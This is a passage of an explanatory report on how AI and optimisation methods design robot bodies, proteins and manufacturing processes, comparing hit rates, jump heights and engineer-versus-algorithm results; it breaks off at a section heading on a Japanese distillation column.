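The oldest approach is to change a robot's body and its controller together. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks that could swim, walk and jump in a simulated world. Each creature inherited its controller along with its body, so it did not have to learn from nothing. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) calls this the pioneering work that revealed how closely form and behaviour depend on each other.

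Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack built physical versions of such robots in 2000. Their program evolved simple crawling machines from bars, motors and artificial neurons. A 3D printer made the bodies, and people only had to fit the motors.

In 2020 Kriegman, Josh Bongard and colleagues introduced xenobots, which the University of Vermont calls the first living robots made entirely from biological cells. An evolutionary program arranged simulated blocks of passive and contracting tissue, and the team then shaped clusters of frog skin and heart cells to match. Heart cells contract by themselves, so there was no controller to train, and the shape alone had to turn the contractions into movement.

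### One controller for many bodies

Researchers can also train one controller on many different bodies and then adjust it briefly for each promising body. *Pretraining-finetuning Framework for Efficient Co-design* (2024) used this approach for a four-legged robot that jumps. For long jumps, the search lengthened the hind legs, which push off, and shortened the front legs. The optimised robot cleared 1.0 metre, compared with 0.8 metres for an earlier method. The 0.8 figure comes from another team's paper, so the better controller may account for some of the difference.

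A shared controller is likely to work best on bodies similar to those it was trained on, so it can bring back a milder form of the bias against unfamiliar designs.

### Following gradients through a simulator

A *differentiable simulator* computes how a small change to the body would affect the whole movement. At each time step it works out the robot's next state from the current one, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x), where x lists the design variables. If the score J depends on the final state s_T, the program starts there and works backwards:

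λ_T = ∂J/∂s_T, λ_t = (∂f/∂s_t)ᵀ λ_{t+1}, dJ/dx = Σ λ_{t+1}ᵀ ∂f/∂x.

Here λ_t measures how much a small disturbance at time t would change the final score. This is the adjoint method applied to motion. Since x can include the controller's settings, the method can improve the body and controller together.

Gradient methods have only a modest advantage over evolutionary methods when a design has few variables. *A Versatile Co-Design Approach For Dynamic Legged Robots* (2021) compared a gradient method with CMA-ES, a popular evolutionary method, on problems with up to 17 variables. In the largest jumping problem, the slowest gradient run took 252 seconds and the slowest CMA-ES run took 600, but the average times were similar. CMA-ES also found designs that were at least as good. Ground contact also makes gradients harder to use, because a foot that lands slightly earlier or later can abruptly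 change the rest of the movement.

A soft robot can have far more variables, since each small piece of its body may be present, absent or able to act as muscle. In October 2023 David Matthews, Kriegman, Bongard and colleagues published a gradient method for designing such robots. It started with a simulated block that was the size of a bar of soap and could only jiggle. After nine attempts and 26 seconds on a laptop, the robot could walk half its body length per second, according to the University of Vermont. Earlier methods could take weeks on a supercomputer.

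The robot has three legs, fins on its back and many holes. Nobody told the program to use legs. The team doesn't know exactly what the holes do, but without them the robot walks worse or not at all. The researchers cast the body in silicone rubber and pumped air in and out to make the legs expand and contract. The robot moved slowly but steadily. The result shows that the search can be very fast and that the design works outside the simulator. The team gave no human designer the same task, so it's unclear whether the body is a good one.

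### The legged metamachines

Kriegman's group followed this with much more athletic robots, which it calls legged metamachines, and published the work in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that people designed. It consists of two rods joined by a sphere containing a motor, a battery and a circuit board. The module is 62 cm long when fully extended and can roll, turn and jump by itself. The software decides only how to connect the modules.

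Each module has 18 docking points, and two modules can join at any pair of points in three orientations, which gives 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 combinations. Removing those in which the modules collide, and counting identical robots once, leaves 435 distinct two-module robots. For N modules, the team estimates 864^(N−1)/N designs, or about 110 billion for five modules.

The program describes each robot, which can have up to five modules, with 16 whole numbers. A neural network trained on 500,000 random robots compresses these into a code of eight continuous numbers. Small changes to the code usually give similar bodies. Bayesian optimisation found better robots by searching these codes than by searching the uncompressed descriptions.

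Every candidate still has to learn to walk. The program first tries 4,096 starting poses with simple rhythmic motor signals, then trains a controller from the best pose for 400,000 time steps. At 20 time steps per second, that is about five and a half hours of simulated practice. Giving all 110 billion five-module robots the same practice would take roughly 70 million simulated years, so the search can test only a tiny fraction of them.

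Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* describes the method as an evolutionary algorithm that breeds and mutates designs, but the published method is Bayesian optimisation. The university also reports that no human engineer would have conceived the resulting bodies. This is doubtful for the three-module robot, the fastest of the three that the team built. People had steered that search towards a tall, symmetrical stance with paired legs, and the robot's body is part of a four-legged robot that the team had designed by hand. The searches for the four-module and five-module robots did not have this extra guidance.

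All three robots worked, and their speed ranking on a flat surface matched the one in simulation. Yu and colleagues do not give the robots' speeds in metres per second. The training reward for speed peaked at 0.6 metres per second and was as low at 1.2 as at a standstill, so the search was not optimising for top speed.

Outdoors, the metamachines crossed sand, mud, grass, tree roots, gravel and uneven bricks. The three designs could also jump, turn in mid-air and get back on their feet after someone flipped them over. For convenience, a remote computer calculated the movements and sent them over Wi-Fi, although each module has enough processing power to control itself.

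The best-known tests, in which the robot loses limbs and keeps moving, used the hand-designed quadruped. The team trained separate controllers for the intact robot and for versions with missing modules, then trained a single network to imitate them all. After the team removed one hind leg, both hind legs or everything except one module, the quadruped moved further with this network than with its original controller. The original controller was an easy baseline because it had not been trained with missing parts. The tests show the value of modular hardware and training for damage, but they provide little evidence about the quality of the bodies the software found.

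The search could not have found the quadruped either. When the team converted the quadruped into the eight-number code and back, it came out with a longer spine and only one hind leg. Comparing the speeds of the quadruped and the software's designs would have been a useful test, because they all use the same modules. Without published speeds, it is unclear whether the search beat the team's own design, let alone a commercial robot dog.

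### Generative models for robot bodies

Newer systems use language models or diffusion models to propose bodies. In *Debate2Create*, one language-model agent edits the body while another criticises the changes and writes the code that rewards the controller. In *RoboMoRe*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025) also had a language model revise the body and reward together, and they report significantly better results than human-engineered designs in eight tasks. Human designs in this field are often a simulator's default bodies, which are convenient test cases rather than an expert's best work.

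Diffusion models have also designed robots that were then built. *DiffuseBot* (2023) generated soft robots, including a gripper that was printed and picked up an object. Kim, Wang and Rus went further in *Generative-AI-Driven Jumping Robot Design Using Diffusion Models*, comparing a built robot with the human design it started from. According to MIT's *Using generative AI to help robots jump higher and land safely*, the user draws a robot and marks the parts that the model may reshape.

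Kim and colleagues designed a diamond-shaped robot that jumps when a motor beside it pulls a cord. A diffusion model proposed new shapes for the robot's rods, and a program repeatedly adjusted the model's inputs towards the shapes that jumped highest in simulation. The team then printed the robots and averaged the results of 25 jumps.

| Rods | Simulated jump | Real jump |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | 0.74 m | 0.39 m |
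| From the diffusion model, before optimisation | 1.04 m | 0.46 m |
| From the diffusion model, after optimisation | 1.19 m | 0.55 m |

The optimised robot jumped 41% higher than the original, a difference far too large to be chance. The real robots reached only about half the simulated height, but the designs ranked in the same order. Some of the improvement may come from the real robots' lower rods, which bend before take-off and may store energy like a spring. The simulation left out this effect because it treated the rods as rigid.

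The team also used the method to redesign the foot. With the new foot, the robot landed upright in 22 of 25 jumps, compared with one in 25 for the original. But the new foot was heavier, and a robot with both the new rods and the new foot jumped 0.42 metres, only about 8% higher than the original rather than 41%. The original robot was the team's own design, and they had shaped its foot by intuition.

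*Transformer Transformer* (Ha, Liu and Song, 2026) generates a complete robot, including its joints, motors and controller, to perform a given movement. The user demonstrates how the robot's hand should move and specifies a reward. A diffusion model that has learned how a wide range of robots behave predicts how each design would perform as it takes shape, and these predictions guide the process towards better designs. This avoids training a new controller for every candidate. In tests with fixed and mobile arms, the method was faster than the search algorithm CMA-ES and found better designs.

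The researchers built one of the designs, which was meant for flinging out a piece of cloth, on ALOHA, a two-armed research robot. It followed the intended movement with 73% less error than the original ALOHA and had a 30% lower top joint speed. This is strong evidence that software can tailor a body to one movement. But the original ALOHA has to handle many tasks, and an engineer who needed it only to fling cloth might also have changed its arms.

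### How searches exploit simulator errors

Searches for robot bodies exploit errors in a simulation, as other optimisers do. Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would exploit any bug that gave them free energy. Some of his creatures could also score well for speed by growing tall and falling over, so he made them settle on the ground before the test began.

If a tall design scores well by falling over, the flaw is in the objective, since a real tall object would fall too. Kim and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with thin rods, which are light and jump well in simulation but are hard to make. Their program gave a score of zero to any rod with less than 40% of the original's cross-section, but such rules work only for faults that someone has thought of.

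A more general defence is to vary the simulation, as NASA's team did for its antennas. Yu and colleagues changed the robots' mass and the ground's friction, added noise to the sensors, and sometimes delayed a command by one step to imitate Wi-Fi delays. Kim and colleagues tested each foot with weights added in different places and with the cord slightly out of position. But too much variation can make learning harder. The metamachines could get stuck standing still because it was smooth and safe, so Yu's team started with mild variation and increased it later.

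Both methods still depend on a reasonably complete model. *Co-design of trajectory and morphology for a vertical jump-climbing robot* (2026) describes a robot that leaps up walls. Software searched for its body design using a simple two-dimensional simulation. The robot works, but it tends to veer to one side, which a two-dimensional simulation cannot show. The search was also sensitive to errors in the model and needed manual adjustment. The researchers suggest testing future bodies in a more accurate three-dimensional simulation, though each test would take longer.

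### Why do people still draw most robots?

According to *BRIDGE* (2026), engineers usually choose a humanoid's proportions, joints and motors by experience and manual tuning, and other specialists then train a controller for the finished body. *BRIDGE* argues that this forces the controller to compensate for poor hardware. *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025) likewise calls for designing humanoids' bodies and controllers together. Matthews says that robots designed by people all look much alike and do well only in limited environments.

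To support its argument, the BRIDGE team built an 88 cm humanoid designed with the help of software. The program started with a standard model of the human body and gave every joint the smallest suitable motor. It then trained controllers to copy recorded human movements. If a joint kept reaching its motor's limit, and the movement succeeded with that limit lifted, the program gave the joint a larger motor. A larger motor is heavier and pushes the neighbouring joints apart, so the program had to rebuild the body and repeat all the tests after each change. It used motor limits measured in experiments instead of the manufacturers' ideal figures.

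In simulation, BRIDGE completed 94.8% of a large set of human movements, compared with 92.7% for K1, the best of three existing humanoids of similar or smaller size. Its lead over K1 was largest for fast, dynamic movements, at 4.7 percentage points. The real robot can do a backflip and dance the Charleston, but the team compared it with the others only in simulation. The software optimised BRIDGE for copying human movement, whereas the other robots' designers may have cared more about strength, durability or ease of repair.

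The best argument for human-designed bodies is that better controllers have achieved so much with them. In the summer of 2026, a humanoid ran 100 metres about two tenths of a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record, according to *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now* (Taylor, 2026). Taylor credits the recent progress to training in simulation and to better AI and hardware. A company that keeps the same body can reuse its controllers, training data, spare parts and factory tooling. A redesign risks losing all of these for what may be a gain of a few percentage points.

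Companies also have reasons to keep robots close to the human shape. Stairs, tools and door handles suit that shape, and recordings of people are the largest source of training examples. A robot with a less human body might move better but learn less from those recordings.

A general-purpose robot is also hard to describe with a single objective. When Ha, Liu and Song used their model to design robots for tossing objects, it tended to design large ones with long arms, which are stable and fast. When they added a penalty for size, it produced smaller ones. A company selling a household robot would have to decide how much floor space, noise and danger to a child to accept in exchange for throwing speed, and then make similar trade-offs for hundreds of other tasks.

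These reasons apply much more strongly to the overall body plan than to the details. BRIDGE kept two arms, two legs and a human outline, and let the software choose the proportions, motors and one waist joint. Companies could use this kind of search and keep the human shape, though they would still have to retrain their controllers.

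## Why did AI succeed at designing proteins, and does the success carry over?

AI's clearest success in designing physical objects has been with proteins. In the early 2020s, researchers often had to make thousands of designs to find a few that worked. By 2026, language-model agents could find working designs for most targets in batches of 30. This success may not carry over to brackets, alloys and robots, because protein design had several advantages that work on them lacks.

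A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Cells use 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 65 has 20⁶⁵, or about 4 × 10⁸⁴, possible sequences. The designer has to find one that folds into a useful shape. A *binder* is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a receptor that a drug is meant to block. Antibodies are the immune system's binders. An *enzyme* is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction.

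### The design pipeline

Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, described a pipeline that is still typical:

1. A diffusion model generates a backbone, the chain without the side groups that distinguish one amino acid from another. It learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Like OAT and MatterGen, it starts from noise, here a random position and orientation for each amino acid, and removes it in up to 200 steps. For a binder, it also receives the target's structure and the spots the binder should touch.
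2. A second network, ProteinMPNN, proposes sequences that should fold into this backbone, typically eight for each.
3. A structure-prediction network, AlphaFold2, predicts how each sequence will fold. The researchers keep a design only if the prediction is confident and close to the intended shape.
4. The laboratory puts DNA encoding the sequence into bacteria, which make the protein, and then measures whether it binds.

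RFdiffusion was made by retraining a structure-prediction network, which worked far better than training from scratch. When one binder it designed was attached to an influenza protein and measured, the binder's backbone differed from the design by an average of only 0.63 ångströms, less than the length of a chemical bond.

### How much have hit rates risen?

The hit rate is the share of tested designs that work. *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone* used an older, physics-based method to make 15,000 to 100,000 designs for each of 13 target sites. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that hit rates in such campaigns were generally below 1% or even 0.01%, depending on the target. RFdiffusion reached 19% with 95 designs per target. On four of its five targets, the hit rate was about 100 times that of the earlier campaigns. Watson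 and colleagues attribute a tenfold gain to RFdiffusion and another tenfold gain to the AlphaFold2 filter, so better checking helped as much as better generation.

Newer systems have tackled other kinds of binder and harder targets. Chai Discovery's Chai-2 designs antibodies (*Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, 2025). *ProteoCraft* (2026) produced small binders for PD-L1, a target of cancer drugs, and antibody fragments for another protein, IFNAR2. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) used a model called Prompteina on GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (2026), Shanehsazzadeh had two Claude models run open-source design programs without human help on any individual design.

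| System | Target | Designs tested | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | Five proteins | 95 per target | 19% |
| Chai-2 (antibodies) | 52 proteins | Up to 20 per target | 16% |
| ProteoCraft (small binders) | PD-L1 | 35 | 83% |
| ProteoCraft (antibody fragments) | IFNAR2 | 9 | 44% |
| Prompteina | GM2A | 89 | 7% |
| Claude models | 15 proteins | 1,320 | 27% |

The hit rates in the table can't be used to rank the systems, because they depend heavily on the target. Of the Claude models' designs, 72 of 90 bound one target and none of 90 bound another. The rates also depend on what counts as a hit. The laboratory classed nine of the GM2A designs as binders, which would be 10%, but the 7% counts only the six that bound most tightly. An earlier campaign against GM2A had found no binders among 30 designs. But if the true hit rate were 7%, all 30 designs would still fail about one time in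 eight, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

The prediction step is also less reliable than the overall success rates suggest. The Claude models ranked their designs mainly by scores from structure-prediction networks, and 49% of their top-ranked designs bound their targets. But the median scores for the three least successful targets were 0.68 to 0.70, barely below the 0.72 for two targets with many binders, so the failures became clear only in laboratory tests.

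Six of the Claude models' targets were also used in open design competitions, whose entrants included experts. The Claude models had a higher hit rate than the competition entries on four of the six targets and a similar rate on the other two. Of the models' 90 designs for RBX1, a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins, 28 bound to it, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries.

The usual measure of how tightly a binder holds on is the dissociation constant, K_D. If the target is present at concentration c, the share of binder molecules holding a target is

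c / (c + K_D),

so a smaller K_D means tighter binding. The best Claude design for RBX1 had a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar (nM), and the competition's winning entry had one of 45 nM in the same test. With 10 nM of RBX1, about 72% of the Claude design's molecules would hold a target, compared with 18% of the winner's. Combining several measurements puts the Claude design at 7.0 nM, which is still much tighter.

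This was not a controlled comparison between AI and experts. The Claude models' reading list contained results from four of the competitions, including the one for RBX1, and their roughly 16,000 words of instructions contained expert knowledge about running a campaign. Shanehsazzadeh did not give human experts the same tools and budget, and does not claim that the designs are better than what experts would have produced.

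### Can a general-purpose model design the protein itself?

The Claude models relied on specialised programs to generate shapes and sequences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small binders by reasoning and writing general-purpose code. Specialised models then supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

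OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of GPT-6.2's protein designs for five targets, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. More than half of those 35 were for one target, IL-17A, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). Three of the other four targets had also been in the RFdiffusion study, and nine of GPT-6.2's designs bound to those three combined.

OpenAI acknowledges that 10.9% is below RFdiffusion's 19%, but notes that hit rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and how they define binding. The Claude models also had a higher hit rate on the receptor IL-7Rα, where 49 of their 90 designs (54%) bound. GPT-6.2 had three hits on that receptor, or about 5% if OpenAI divided its designs about evenly among its targets. The laboratories and methods differed, but a gap this large suggests that language models still do better when they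 use specialised generators than when they replace them.

GPT-6 models had much higher hit rates when they started from proteins that already bound their target. In one experiment, they redesigned the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. This task is easier because the original shape already fits the target.

The specialised models' lead may not last. In a computational test of building proteins around a fixed piece, a newer internal OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. Users can also give the GPT-6 models detailed instructions in ordinary language, such as how many helices to include. But these models are still behind at predicting complete structures, and the pipeline needs those predictions to filter designs.

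### Designed proteins and natural ones

Designed proteins can bind their targets more tightly than natural ones. Watson and colleagues used RFdiffusion to build new proteins around the short piece of the natural protein p53 that binds another protein, MDM2. The best design bound MDM2 with a K_D of 0.5 nM, compared with 600 nM for the natural piece alone (a lower K_D means tighter binding). Tighter binding is an advantage in a drug meant to block MDM2, but evolution was probably not selecting for the tightest binding, since cells often need proteins to separate again.

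Enzymes are harder to design because an enzyme has to hold the reacting molecule, help it through a short-lived intermediate state and release the product, and a small error in the position of a few atoms can stop it from working. RFdiffusion could design new proteins around the active sites of natural enzymes, but Watson and colleagues checked these designs only by computer. Designed enzymes have usually been much slower than good natural ones, the fastest of which can process about a million molecules per second. Chemists often have to improve designed enzymes with rounds of mutation and selection in the laboratory. Design is more useful for reactions that no known natural enzyme performs.

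### Do the same conditions hold elsewhere?

One argument that AI should soon transform the design of brackets, alloys and robots is that it transformed protein design within a few years, and all of these involve searching a huge design space. How far the argument holds depends on whether those fields share the conditions that helped with proteins: a large public archive, one standard way to make any design, cheap parallel tests and a clear score.

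The Protein Data Bank contains well over 200,000 structures scientists have measured over half a century. Designers can also draw on the sequences of natural proteins, nearly all of which come from organisms that survived. Biohub, a research organisation, trained a model on about 2.8 billion sequences. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* describes Biohub's atlas of a billion structures, but these are predictions, so the atlas adds much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

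Nothing similar exists for brackets, because companies usually keep their CAD files and test results private. GE's contest attracted nearly 700 bracket designs, but GE tested only ten. Alloy designers have plenty of known crystal structures in the ICSD, but an alloy's strength also depends on how the manufacturer heats, rolls and cools it, which isn't part of the crystal structure. Robot designers often have to generate their own examples. The metamachine team trained its network on random bodies, which evolution had not selected for working well.

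Proteins are also unusually easy to make. Any sequence of amino acids can be written as DNA, and the same cells or cell extracts can produce very different proteins. One of the laboratories that tested the Claude models' designs produced all but 61 of the 1,296. 3D printing is the closest equivalent for brackets, but the printed part may need supports, heat treatment and machining, and its strength can depend on the direction of printing. A new alloy may need its own processing recipe, and a new robot needs motors, bearings and wiring that fit together. Standard modules like those in the metamachines reduce this problem for robots, but they rule out most other body designs.

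DNA also makes proteins easy to test in bulk. Researchers can give each yeast cell the DNA for a different design, and the cell displays that protein on its surface. They add a fluorescent version of the target, and a machine separates out the cells that glow. Sequencing the DNA in those cells reveals which designs bound. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reports screening about 80,000 designs this way. By contrast, a bracket has to go into a test rig, and a fatigue test can take millions of load cycles. Small alloy samples are easier to test in parallel, but corrosion can take months to appear. A robot can't be judged until it has a controller suited to its body.

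The difference in scoring is smaller. K_D, a bracket's stiffness and the height of a robot's jump are all physical quantities that different laboratories can measure, and each covers only part of what the customer needs. Shanehsazzadeh's study did not test whether any of the binders had a useful biological effect. In tests of binders for 127 targets, NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* had hits on the intended target for 115, but off-target hits for all 127. A drug that binds to the wrong proteins can be useless or harmful. Protein designers have a clear score partly because they stop at binding, and most of the work of developing a drug comes afterwards.

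### Could simulation or automated laboratories fill the gaps?

Simulation can replace an archive of examples where the physics is well understood. Protein designers needed examples partly because older programs calculated energies inaccurately and could explore only some of the possible shapes. Finite-element analysis predicts the stiffness of a bracket much more reliably, so topology optimisation worked without training data. Antenna designers could similarly rely on simulations based on Maxwell's equations.

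This also limits the comparison with proteins. AI gave protein designers good predictions they had lacked, whereas engineers could already predict stiffness well. A network trained on finite-element results can give answers faster, but it can't learn about wear or poor welds if the simulation leaves them out, so engineers have to test real parts for those problems.

Automated laboratories could supply such tests, and there is good evidence that repeated experiments help with molecules. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind a target, and used the laboratory results to plan the next round. For thrombin, a blood-clotting protein, the hit rate rose from 0% in the first round to 26% in the second and 42% in the third. The first designs failed because they stuck to the short sequences that the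 laboratory attaches to each strand, which the agents could correct once they had the results. For a second protein, the rate fell from 10% to 4% when a stricter test removed false hits, then rose to 34%. Folding software could reject badly shaped strands, but laboratory tests were still necessary because the software didn't account for the target.

However, aptamers have the same advantages as proteins, since any sequence is easy to make and sequencing can identify the successful ones in a mixture. The experiment therefore shows that feedback helps where manufacture and testing are already standardised. The A-Lab has automated both for inorganic powders, but only 30% of its recipes produced the target material. An equivalent laboratory for robots would have to assemble each body, train a controller and test the machine until it wore out, using motors that cost far more than a strand of DNA.

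## What has AI improved on production lines?

A factory makes the same product over and over, so software that works on the production process can learn from a steady supply of physical results, which designers of brackets and robots seldom have. The software chooses machine settings, controls a process while it runs, or inspects the output, but it doesn't change the product's design. The longest-running success is a learned controller that has operated part of a Japanese chemical plant for more than four years. Algorithms have also found machine settings that experts had missed, though they have done best with an expert's help.

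### How an algorithm chooses the next trial

An engineer who sets up a machine for a new material has to choose values such as laser power and speed, and every trial uses up time and material. Bayesian optimisation suits this work because it needs few trials. Its statistical model is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. For any untried setting x, the model gives a predicted result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near earlier trials and larger far from them. One common rule tries the setting with the highest value of

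α(x) = μ(x) + √β σ(x),

where a larger β favours exploration. Suppose the model predicts that one setting will cut 3.2 wafers an hour, give or take 0.1, and another 3.0, give or take 0.4. With β = 1 the scores are 3.3 and 3.4, so the program tries the second. If that setting turns out to be slow, the trial has still reduced the uncertainty about similar ones.

### Printing a rocket alloy with a weaker laser

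GRCop-42 is an alloy of copper, chromium and niobium that NASA developed for rocket combustion chambers. It is hard to 3D-print because copper reflects most of the infrared light from an ordinary printing laser and quickly carries away the heat it does absorb. Most users therefore choose lasers of 2 to 4 kilowatts. Materials engineers at Washington State University wanted to print it with less than 1 kilowatt, but 37 combinations of settings they tried over several months failed.

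*Discovery of Feasible 3D Printing Configurations for Metal Alloys* (Fadhel, Zuckschwerdt and colleagues, 2026) describes printing trials chosen by an algorithm. The printer feeds metal powder into a laser beam, which melts it onto a layer of Inconel, a nickel alloy. At each of four laser powers, the algorithm could vary the powder feed rate, gas flow, scan speed, layer height and thickness of the Inconel, giving about 102 million possible combinations (100 × 15 × 29 × 46 × 51).

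Each print either worked or failed, and the team wanted several settings that worked rather than one best setting, so it used *active search*, a relative of Bayesian optimisation. The algorithm estimated a setting's chance of success from the five most similar past trials, beginning with the 37 failures. It then added the number of later successes it could expect once it knew the result. A trial that would probably fail could therefore still be worth running if its result helped the algorithm choose the remaining trials.

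In three months and 40 trials, ten at each power, the algorithm found six settings that worked: one at 950 watts, one at 700, three at 600 and one at 500. Fadhel and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the metal printers on the market have lasers of 500 to 1,000 watts, so these settings might let many more workshops print the alloy.

They compare the 40 trials with testing all 102 million combinations, which nobody would do. The engineers' 37 failures are a better baseline. If every trial had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all six successes falling among the algorithm's 40 would have been about 1.6%. However, the algorithm started with the results of those failures and searched within limits set by experts. The engineers might also have succeeded with 40 more trials, and the team did not test randomly chosen settings for comparison.

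A print counted as successful if it stayed solid, with few defects, after machining. The team made cylinders for mechanical testing but does not report their strength or how reliably the settings work when repeated. It attributes the successes to fast scanning and thin layers. Four of the six prints used speeds of 1,550 to 1,600 mm per minute, but the one at 500 watts used 250 mm per minute, and six prints are too few to establish a rule.

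### Engineers against algorithms

Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, tested engineers and algorithms on the same task. In plasma etching, an electrically charged gas removes material from a silicon wafer, and engineers have to find a recipe of pressures, powers, gas flows and temperatures that gives the right shape. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players chose 11 settings to etch a deep, narrow hole in a simulation. Each recipe cost a player $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

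The best of six professional engineers reached the target for $105,000. Three versions of Bayesian optimisation, with no prior knowledge of etching, made 100 attempts each, and only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the engineer's. One failed attempt was allowed to continue and eventually cost $739,000.

The algorithms did much better when the winning engineer started the work, then handed over the data and a narrower range for each setting. The median cost fell to $52,000 with the best algorithm and the best-timed handover. When the handover came very early, the algorithms still did worse than the engineer more often than not. When it came late, the engineer had already paid for trials that gave the algorithm little useful information.

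The engineers knew roughly where to look, but they struggled near the end, when six measurements had to be within tolerance at once. They changed only one or two settings in 95% of their recipes so that they could understand the effect. The algorithms changed many settings together, which helps when correcting the hole's width spoils its depth.

The pricing put the algorithms at a disadvantage. They submitted recipes one at a time, at $2,000 each, while an engineer who submitted four together paid $1,250 each. They also began with 32 random recipes, which would have cost $33,000 as a single batch. But the researchers found the best handover point only by trying five, and an engineer on a real project would have to guess it. Another limitation is that the simulator is "not precisely predictive" of real etching, according to Lam's later talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process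 Development*.

A follow-up with a co-author from Lam claims a much larger improvement. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports that a neural network found a recipe in five iterations, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combined approach and 84 for a senior engineer. The researchers took the last two figures from the 2023 contest and did not rerun either method on their own simulation. The five iterations also exclude the data used beforehand to train an imitation of the machine. The method as described uses the derivatives of the machine's output with respect to its settings, which a simulation can supply but an etching machine can't.

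Language models might provide some of the knowledge that Lam's algorithms lacked. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives a language model process manuals and access to the chip's layout so that it can write rules for correcting the distortions that occur when light prints a pattern onto a wafer. The researchers evaluated it with ten runs of a commercial program per case, not on printed wafers. *Intelligent Optimization of Gas-Assisted Electrospinning via LLM-Guided Bayesian Inference* describes laboratory experiments on making very thin fibres, in which Bayesian optimisation proposed three settings per round and a language model proposed two.

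### Cutting real wafers

The division of labour from Lam's game also worked on an industrial machine. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used a laser to cut finished wafers into separate chips. The laser passes over each line three times to clear the top layers, cut through the wafer and repair the edges. The algorithm adjusted 11 settings to make the cutting faster and the chips stronger, while trying to avoid cracks and chipped edges.

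Strength tests break chips, so the algorithm first ran 117 trials that needed only a microscope. It then ran 57 more trials that included strength tests in the most promising region. The search took about three weeks and four wafers. An engineer usually needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers, but a technician could run the algorithm's trials.

| Settings | Wafers per hour | Strength, front / back (MPa) | Cutting lines with chipping | Met all requirements |
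|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.70 | 496 / 397 | 50% | No |
| Standard, refined by an engineer | 3.01 | 443 / 419 | 1% | Yes |
| Best setting tried by the algorithm | 2.81 | 496 / 394 | 2% | Yes |
| Best setting predicted by its final model | 3.25 | 475 / 424 | 10% | Yes |
| The predicted setting, refined by an engineer | 4.03 | 444 / 388 | 5% | Yes |

The algorithm's own best settings were 8% faster than the engineer's and caused more chipping, though still within the limit. Leeftink and colleagues emphasise a 34% improvement, which came after an engineer refined the algorithm's settings. Some of that gain may come from the engineer's extra work, because nobody further refined the engineer's original settings.

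The model was less reliable when the team gave more weight to speed. Its suggested setting cut 3.34 wafers an hour but cracked the corners of 16% of the chips, above the limit of 10%. The team also tested each final setting on only one wafer, and several of its members work for ASMPT, which makes the machine. Still, this is much better evidence than a simulation, because the team cut real products and compared the result with an engineer's work on the same machine.

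### How does learned control differ from ordinary control?

The settings of a laser cutter stay fixed during each pass, but a chemical plant or a heating system needs constant adjustment. The usual method is PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control. The controller measures the error e, which is the gap between the target and the actual value, such as the level of liquid in a tank. It then sets a valve or heater to

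u = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt.

The first term responds to the present error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants. PID needs no model of the process, but a single loop normally links one measurement to one valve and reacts only after an error has appeared.

*Model-predictive control* uses a model to predict what a series of future actions would do. At each step, it finds the series that best meets its objective within the limits, carries out the first action, measures the result and plans again. It can coordinate several valves, or warm a building before electricity becomes more expensive, but someone has to build the model first.

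In reinforcement learning, the program learns a policy, u = π(x), which gives an action for each state x of the process. It tries to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where each r is a reward, for example for using little energy, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Learning by trial and error on a real plant could be dangerous, so engineers usually train the policy on a simulator or on past records. The two methods overlap, because some reinforcement-learning programs learn a model and then plan with it.

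Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested each method for a month on the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, and after adjusting for the weather, reinforcement learning saved 20.9% of the energy (95% confidence interval 2.6–38.3%) and model-predictive control saved 18.1% (4.4–30.9%). The intervals overlap too much to show which method is better.

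The learned controller also kept the house cooler, so some of its savings came from providing less heat, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. A constant temperature is also an easy baseline, since a household that already turns its heating down at night would save less. The controller's clearer advantage was in setup, which the researchers estimate would take six days of work for another house, compared with nine for model-predictive control.

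### A distillation column in Japan

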